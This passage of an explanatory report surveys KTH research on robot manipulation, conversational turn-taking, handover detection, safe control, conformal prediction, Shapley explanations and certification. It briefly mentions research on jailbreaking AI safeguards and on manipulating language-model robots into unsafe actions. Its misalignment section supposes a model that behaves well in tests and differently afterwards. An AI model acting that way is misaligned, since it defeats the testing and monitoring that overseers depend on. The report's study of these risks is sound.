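In tests on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per condition, PALM's performance fell by 24 per cent and behaviour cloning's by 77 per cent. Those averages include a test meant to represent a change of robot, in which the researchers only disguised the gripper. In the trials where they moved the objects or the camera, PALM's performance fell by about 36 per cent and behaviour cloning's by 85 per cent. PALM is still a large improvement, but the gap between simulation and reality is wider than the overall averages indicate.

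A second camera on the robot's wrist solves much of the problem by itself. In simulation, it reduced the loss to 15 per cent for behaviour cloning and 4 per cent for PALM. PALM is therefore most useful for existing recordings made with a single outside camera. It also needs a fixed, calibrated camera and a flat work surface, which rules out a robot that moves around a home. PALM might also work poorly with cloth, since the far edge of a shirt can matter as much as the corner in the gripper.

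### Predicting when a speaker will finish

A robot that helps people at home also has to talk with them, and timing its replies is difficult too. A simple voice assistant waits for a silence of fixed length before it answers. With a short wait, it interrupts people who pause to think, while a long wait slows the conversation. Gabriel Skantze's group at KTH's Department of Speech, Music and Hearing builds models that predict the end of a speaker's turn before the silence begins.

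TurnGPT is a language model trained on transcripts with a marker at each change of speaker. After every word, it estimates the probability that the marker comes next. That probability should be low after "I'd like a" and much higher after "I'd like a coffee".

Voice Activity Projection (VAP) works from sound, so it can use intonation and pauses. Many times a second, it uses the recent audio and the record of who has been speaking to estimate the probability of each possible pattern of speech and silence for both speakers over the next few moments. Adding the probabilities of the patterns in which the other person starts talking gives the probability of a change of turn. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the rest of each recording shows who spoke next. KTH trained VAP on about 2,000 hours of telephone conversations.

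In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) applied turn-taking models to live conversation rather than recordings. The group's robot experiments used Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, made by a company that Skantze co-founded. According to KTH, the models led to fewer interruptions and faster responses.

Telephone speech lacks the visual cues people give with their eyes and hands when they talk in a kitchen. Other groups have since added video, and *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation* (2026) reports that non-verbal information can improve the predictions. KTH's researchers found that turn-taking cues are largely specific to each language, so a robot for Swedish homes would probably need training on Swedish conversations.

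### Recognising a handover

Handing over an object poses a similar timing problem. A robot that reaches out too late keeps the person waiting, but it gets in the way if it reaches out whenever a hand approaches. *Early Detection of Human Handover Intentions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) compares brain activity, gaze and hand motion as possible early signals that a person intends to hand something over.

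Fifteen people sat across a table from a robot and moved a sponge 90 times each. In a third of the trials they handed it to the robot. In the others they either moved it to its final place themselves or put it down for the robot to pick up. Every action began with the same movement, so the start of the reach revealed little about which action would follow. The participants wore a cap that measured brain activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and glasses that tracked their eyes, while a camera on the robot followed their hands. Because of technical faults, the EEG and hand-motion analyses each included only 13 participants.

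The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen handover a higher score than a randomly chosen other action. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows how long after the "Go" signal a neural network reached each AUC level for the median participant.

| AUC | Gaze | Hand motion | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.25 s | 2.25 s | not reached |
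| 0.80 | 1.75 s | 2.75 s | not reached |
| 0.90 | 2.75 s | not reached | not reached |

Gaze was about a second ahead of hand motion here, and up to two seconds ahead with a simpler statistical model. Some participants took up to a second to start moving after "Go", so the delays measured from the start of movement are shorter than those in the table. Predictions made before any movement were much less accurate. A model that combined all three signals did better than chance about one second before "Go", but not by enough to steer a robot.

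Gaze probably helps identify handovers because people look where the object is going. From the moment the instruction appeared until three seconds after "Go", the median share of time spent looking at the robot was 34 per cent in handovers and about 17 per cent in the other actions. A real kitchen has more places to look than the experiment did. The researchers also trained separate models for each participant and analysed the recordings afterwards, while a hidden experimenter controlled the robot's arm. The group leaves building a robot that detects handovers in real time to future work. Its results favour eye tracking over EEG, which also requires gel on the scalp and a fairly still head.

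### Humanoids for home care

KTH is bringing these lines of work together in Situated Agentic Interaction (SAInt), a five-year project with funding from the Promobilia Foundation. SAInt is separate from Situated Artificial Intelligence, the cluster of excellence KTH leads. The project will study how humanoid robots could support older people with mobility difficulties, people with cognitive impairments and people with autism, according to KTH's *Robots to be tested in the home* (2026).

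Three researchers lead the work. Joakim Gustafson studies when a robot should offer help and how it should speak. Kragic works on a three-dimensional model of the room and of what the person is doing. Noémie Jaquier, an assistant professor funded by WASP, works on making physical help safe at close range. The lab has two humanoids for the project, from Rainbow Robotics and Unitree, and plans to have five.

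KTH's *SAInt Robotic Partners for Life* sets out five kitchen scenarios of increasing difficulty:

- As an observer, the robot watches a person do a task and builds a model of it.
- As an apprentice, it asks the person to repeat or explain steps.
- As an instructor, it guides the person through a fixed plan and waits to hear that each step is done.
- As a teacher, it changes the plan according to what the person does and seems to understand.
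- As a collaborator, it agrees with the person on who does what, and they cook together.

The order makes sense because the robot doesn't have to share physical work until the last stage, and the early stages produce data for the later ones. Tests start in KTH's laboratory kitchen, and the researchers hope to move on to real homes.

KTH acknowledges that research on humanoids as practical support is at an early stage and that one of the main open questions is how people will react. In an earlier KTH project, six people aged 63 to 66 cooked with two versions of an AI chef, which a human secretly operated. They found the chatty version more aware and intelligent than the one that only gave instructions. The participants were few and fairly young for pensioners, so the results are limited evidence about people over 80, the group whose growth KTH gives as a reason for the humanoid project.

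### One large model or several parts

Kragic sees foundation models as part of what makes SAInt possible. At the project's launch in May 2026, she said that generative AI, with language and vision models, now lets robots understand speech and interpret what is happening around them. Robot designs differ in how much one such model controls. A modular design has separate parts for perception, planning and movement, which engineers can test or replace individually, while an end-to-end design uses a single network to turn camera images into movements.

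Kragic discusses this choice in a video interview for ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2025). Her recent papers lean towards modules. PALM, which she co-wrote, concludes that separating coarse movement from a precise local policy is promising. The handover study, which she also co-wrote, describes foundation models as promising but notes that they need a lot of data and memory, and that current ones are not built for signals such as gaze or EEG.

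Kevin Black, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and others took the opposite approach with π₀ (2024), a general robot model that turns images and written instructions into movements. Moletta and colleagues count it among advances that use large sets of demonstrations to generalise across tasks. The argument for this approach is that every division made by hand builds in assumptions, such as PALM's that the table is flat, while a model trained on enough varied data can also learn the exceptions.

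Wang and colleagues compared PALM with small networks trained on a few hundred demonstrations, not with a model like π₀, so their results don't show which approach works better. They do show that a modular design helps when data is scarce, as it usually is in a university lab. The two approaches can also be combined, and the paper suggests using a foundation model for the coarse movements as a next step.

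KTH is also trying to reduce the shortage of data. Pokorny's CloudGripper has 32 small robot arms that researchers anywhere can operate over the internet, and it has produced more than 1,000 hours of video of robots pushing objects. But pushing is much simpler than folding a shirt, so researchers working with cloth will still have to record many of their own demonstrations.

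## Checking whether a learned system can be trusted

KTH's clothes-folding robots failed mostly in situations unlike their training data. A failed fold wastes a few minutes, but the same kind of failure in a truck, a drone or a hospital can injure someone. Before using a learned model there, engineers want evidence that the machine will stay within safe limits, that its predictions come with an accurate measure of their uncertainty, that particular predictions can be explained when people need it, and that the whole system can withstand attack. Meeting one of these requirements does little to meet the others. For example, a drone that never hits anything may still run on software that nobody can explain or that an attacker can take over.

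### Staying within safe limits

A controller is the program that decides, many times a second, what a machine's motors do next. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) makes this decision by simulating many possible movements. It adds random changes to its current plan to get hundreds of variations, simulates where each would take the machine over the next few moments, and works out a cost J, for example for straying from a route. Each variation then gets a weight

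w = exp(−(J − J_min) / β) / η

where J_min is the lowest cost, β sets how strongly the cheapest variations dominate, and η makes the weights add up to 1. If β is 1 and three variations cost 1, 2 and 4, their weights are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The weighted average of the variations becomes the new plan. The machine carries out the first step of it, and the process starts again.

The simulation needs the machine's physical parameters, such as a drone's mass. If these are wrong, a route that is clear in the simulation may end in a crash. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that learns the parameters while the machine is moving. Matti Vahs and Jana Tumova are at KTH, the other researchers are at MIT and ETH Zürich, and WASP paid for part of the work.

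The controller starts with many guesses at the unknown parameters. After each movement it shifts them towards values that would explain what the machine just did, but keeps them spread out so that it doesn't settle on a wrong value too early. To test a plan, it simulates the plan under a random sample of the guesses and gives each simulation the score

s = −min h(x)

where h(x) measures how far position x is from a forbidden zone and is negative inside it. The minimum covers the whole simulated movement, so a single moment inside the zone makes the score positive. For a required safety probability of 90 per cent, the controller uses ten guesses, and a plan passes only if the machine stays out of the zone in all ten simulations. Meanwhile, the controller prepares a backup plan that ignores the task and only maximises the safety margin. The machine follows the backup whenever the main plan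 fails the test.

The researchers simulated a cart that balances a pole without crossing a line, and a small drone that flies in circles within a height limit. The true masses of the cart and pole differed from the assumed ones by up to 10 per cent, and the drone's mass and resistance to turning differed by up to 50 per cent. The researchers ran each controller 100 times on each simulated machine.

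| Controller | Cart: runs with a violation | Drone: runs with a violation | Drone: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MPPI, assumed parameters | 36 | 90 | 0.16 |
| MPPI with random parameters, no learning | 0 | 26 | 0.41 |
| GPMPC, which learns a correction between laps | 0 | 22 | 0.38 |
| New controller | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Plain MPPI, true parameters | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Plain MPPI followed the circle about as closely as the new controller but broke the height limit in nine runs out of ten, so tracking error alone would not have revealed the problem. The new controller's lack of violations in 100 runs is strong evidence, but its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The backup plan helped most when the drone could detect height limits only from within 40 centimetres. In that test, five runs in 100 broke a limit with the backup, compared with 14 without it.

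The 90 per cent guarantee covers one short plan. The controller makes 50 plans a second, so the guarantee does not imply that 90 per cent of whole flights are safe. It also assumes that the guesses come from the true probability distribution of the parameters. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of guesses only approximates this distribution and that the controller may occasionally break the guarantee.

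They also flew a real 41-gram drone carrying a 23-gram load on a cable of unknown length. The drone and its load hit nothing, and after a lap or two the drone took tighter routes around the obstacles as its estimate of the cable's length improved. When the researchers left air resistance on the swinging load out of the model, the controller overestimated the length and never took the tighter routes. That omission made the drone more cautious, but a different one could make it less cautious.

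### Measuring confidence

The test with ten guesses applies conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. The method turns a model's single prediction into a range or set of possible answers that contains the true value in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage. It works best when added to a model that already predicts well, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

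In Jönköping University's *Can we trust machine learning?* (2024), Henrik Boström, a professor of computer science at KTH, describes his field as reliable machine learning, especially explainability and "prediction with confidence". His project at Digital Futures grew out of work on predicting sepsis with Karolinska, vehicle maintenance needs with Scania, and economic output with a Swedish government agency. According to Digital Futures' *Henrik Boström*, the project is to produce Python packages that add uncertainty estimates and explanations to existing models. Boström has written about crepes, a Python package for conformal prediction.

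Suppose a model predicts how many days a truck part will last. An engineer takes 99 past cases that played no part in the training, known as calibration cases, and calculates how far off the model was in each. To miss the truth in only 10 per cent of new cases, the engineer sorts these errors and uses as a cut-off the one with rank

⌈(99 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 90

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest error is 18 days and the model predicts 60 days for a new part, the range is 42 to 78 days.

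If the new part comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old errors. The range contains the true value if the new error is among the 90 smallest. Under the general theory, average coverage is between 90 and 91 per cent when no two errors are equal. Here it is exactly 90 per cent, because 100 × 0.9 is a whole number.

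This 90 per cent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected and over all new cases. With one particular calibration set of 99, the real coverage will usually be between 83 and 95 per cent. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. If a tenth of patients have a rare condition, a sepsis model could cover only half of these patients and about 94 per cent of the others, and still reach 90 per cent overall.

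A more serious problem arises when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the old errors were spread evenly between 0 and 20 days, which puts the cut-off at about 18. The company then sends its trucks to a colder region, where every error doubles. The errors now run from 0 to 40 days, so a range of plus or minus 18 days contains the true value only 45 per cent of the time. The software still labels it a 90 per cent range, and the engineer gets no warning.

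Statisticians have developed versions of conformal prediction for changing conditions. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) cites several of them, along with Boström's paper on crepes. An adaptive version widens its ranges after misses and narrows them after successes, but it needs the true answers fairly soon, which is difficult if the part lasts a year.

Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged, whereas Martin Trapp, an assistant professor at KTH with WASP funding, works on models that represent uncertainty themselves. His group uses Bayesian statistics, in which a model keeps many plausible settings of its internal numbers instead of one. If these settings lead to very different predictions, the uncertainty is high. The group also studies probabilistic circuits, networks of sums and products whose structure makes it practical to calculate certain probabilities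 exactly. Trapp is particularly interested in applying such ideas efficiently to large language models and models that combine language with images. According to WASP's *Postdoc in probabilistic machine learning*, the group will release its methods as open-source software. These are research aims and do not show how well the methods work on a large language model.

### Explaining a prediction

An accurate range still doesn't tell a doctor why a model considers a patient at risk. Suppose a model gives a patient a sepsis score of 50, compared with 0 for average values of temperature and heart rate. The patient's temperature alone would raise the score to 10 and the heart rate alone to 20. Temperature therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after heart rate, an average of 20. Heart rate adds 20 or 40, an average of 30. These averages are called Shapley values, and they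 add up to the 50 points. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only that group has its real values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The number of groups doubles with every added input, reaching about a million with 20 inputs. Most programs therefore only estimate the values, and the estimate may misrepresent the model.

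Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, built the explanation into the model instead. Amr Alkhatib is at Örebro University, and the other three researchers, including Boström, have KTH affiliations. In their method, ViaSHAP, a network first outputs a contribution φᵢ for each input and then adds the contributions up to get its prediction V. Training reduces

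L = prediction error + β (V(x_S) − V(0) − Σ φᵢ(x))²

where V(x_S) is the prediction when the network receives only a random group S of the inputs, V(0) is the prediction when it receives none, and the sum covers the contributions of that group. The squared term is large when the stated contributions don't match how the network behaves with those inputs alone.

The researchers checked ViaSHAP's explanations on 25 public datasets against Shapley values from KernelSHAP, a slow method that they ran until its values settled. They compared the two sets of values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. With default settings, the ViaSHAP version that predicted best had a median similarity of 0.89, ranging from 0.47 to 0.97. Leaving out the last step, which turns scores into probabilities, raised the median to 0.98. FastSHAP, an existing quick estimator, reached 0.96 when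 it explained the same models. On the hardest dataset, ViaSHAP had a similarity of 0.68 and FastSHAP 0.42. Explaining 1,000 predictions from that dataset took KernelSHAP 12 hours and ViaSHAP a few thousandths of a second.

The explanations did not make the predictions worse. The best version of ViaSHAP performed statistically as well as XGBoost and random forests, two standard methods for data in tables. But a version based on a more common type of neural network did worse.

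A second test directly measured whether the explanations identified what the model used. The researchers took small photographs in ten categories, ranked the parts of each image by their contribution, and either kept or removed the top half. One ViaSHAP network scored 0.997 out of 1 with only the top half and 0.554 with the top half removed. When FastSHAP chose the top half for the same network, the scores were 0.978 and 0.778. ViaSHAP was therefore better at finding the parts the network relied on.

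These results are good evidence that the explanations reflect the model, but a model can rely on the wrong things. If a sepsis model had learned to use the name of the ward, an accurate explanation would reveal this without showing what made the patient ill. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that their explanations may miss causes and mislead users, and that attackers could use them to find a model's weak points. To use ViaSHAP, a hospital that already has an unexplained model would also have to train a new one.

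### Certification and attack

Among other subjects, TECoSA, the Center for Trustworthy Edge Computing Systems and Applications, studies how to combine such evidence to decide whether a product is safe enough to use. The centre brings together KTH and 19 industrial partners. Edge computing means processing data on or near a machine instead of in a distant data centre. Vinnova's *Trustworthy Edge Computing Systems and Applications* lists a grant of SEK 36 million for the centre from November 2024 to December 2029.

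Certification usually involves an outside assessor. The developer has to provide an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe or reliable in a given environment. For the drone described above, the developer might argue that it stays below a height limit in a certain building, with evidence including simulations and real flights. The developer would also have to state assumptions, such as how far the drone's mass may differ from its nominal value.

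AI makes this harder because machines increasingly work in open environments and their software changes after approval, which can make the old evidence out of date. The project in TECoSA's *Trustworthiness Assurance*, with Martin Törngren as contact, studies how to combine simulation with real tests and how to update an assurance case as the product changes. It also studies monitors that check a system while it runs. For example, a monitor could count how often the true value falls outside a 90 per cent range and raise an alarm when this becomes more frequent.

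Engineers have traditionally made critical systems trustworthy by giving each one its own computer with enough capacity for the worst case. TECoSA argues that this doesn't scale to edge computing, where many applications have to share open infrastructure that also gives attackers more ways to get in. Street tests could make a delivery robot look more capable than it is if pedestrians help it. Xinyan Yu, a postdoctoral fellow at Digital Futures, studies how pedestrians step aside for these robots and free them when they get stuck.

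Attackers can also target the learned model itself. Jailbreaking AI, a Digital Futures seed project, aims to map how people can get around the safeguards of generative AI for socially harmful purposes such as manipulation and intimate surveillance. Another project, EdgeWise, concerns humanoid robots run by models that combine vision, language and movement. According to Digital Futures, recent studies show that people can manipulate robots controlled by language models into unsafe actions. In EdgeWise, the robot is meant to write its plan as code. Before the robot moves, other software checks the code by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification.

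A model may also memorise personal data from its training. A KTH group led by Tobias Oechtering is studying how to measure what a model has retained about one person and how much of it the law requires the owner to delete. People with unusual data are the hardest to protect. Differential privacy, the most common privacy method, can protect them only by making the results much less accurate.

### How far this applies to misaligned general AI

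Most of this work concerns a particular machine or prediction task, so it may offer little help with misalignment, in which a general AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The objection is largely right about the methods with the best results. Vahs and colleagues' controller requires a formula for the forbidden zone, and nobody has a similar formula for acting against the developers' intentions. Conformal prediction requires test cases that resemble later use. If a model behaved well in tests and differently afterwards, the guarantee would fail just when people needed it. Shapley values can show which inputs affected an answer, but not what aim the model was pursuing.

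The objection is weaker against formal verification. In TRUST-SW, a Digital Futures project whose leaders include Martin Monperrus and Marco Chiesa, language models are meant to write software together with material for proving it correct. Such a proof would hold even if the model were misaligned, because it concerns only the code. But language models are also meant to translate people's requests into the specification, with little or no human supervision. If the model gets the specification wrong, the proof shows only that the code meets that wrong specification. Trapp's interest in large language models and the research on jailbreaking also concern general-purpose AI, though both address unreliability and misuse more than misalignment.

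Web searches in English and Swedish found no alignment paper by KTH researchers and no statement on catastrophic risk signed by them, though either may exist. The closest thing to a position is KTH's 2026 interview with Danica Kragic, *Voting rights are not for robots*. She does not believe that robots will take over and regards them as a tool, like a phone or a car. But she also says that large laboratories and financial interests can lead to unforeseen consequences that cause great harm, and that regulation then becomes important. She is mainly concerned with how people and companies use the technology. Elsewhere in Sweden, Olle Häggström of Chalmers treats AI itself as a possible cause of catastrophe in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*.

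In February 2026 Henriette Cramer gave a seminar at KTH, *Safe(r) AI*, on the difficulty of putting widely accepted safety principles into practice and the growing pressure on safety teams in industry. KTH plans a Center for AI with three research areas: the foundations of AI, its use in scientific discovery, and its use in technology and society. KTH gives ethics, fairness and liability as examples of critical issues in the foundations area.
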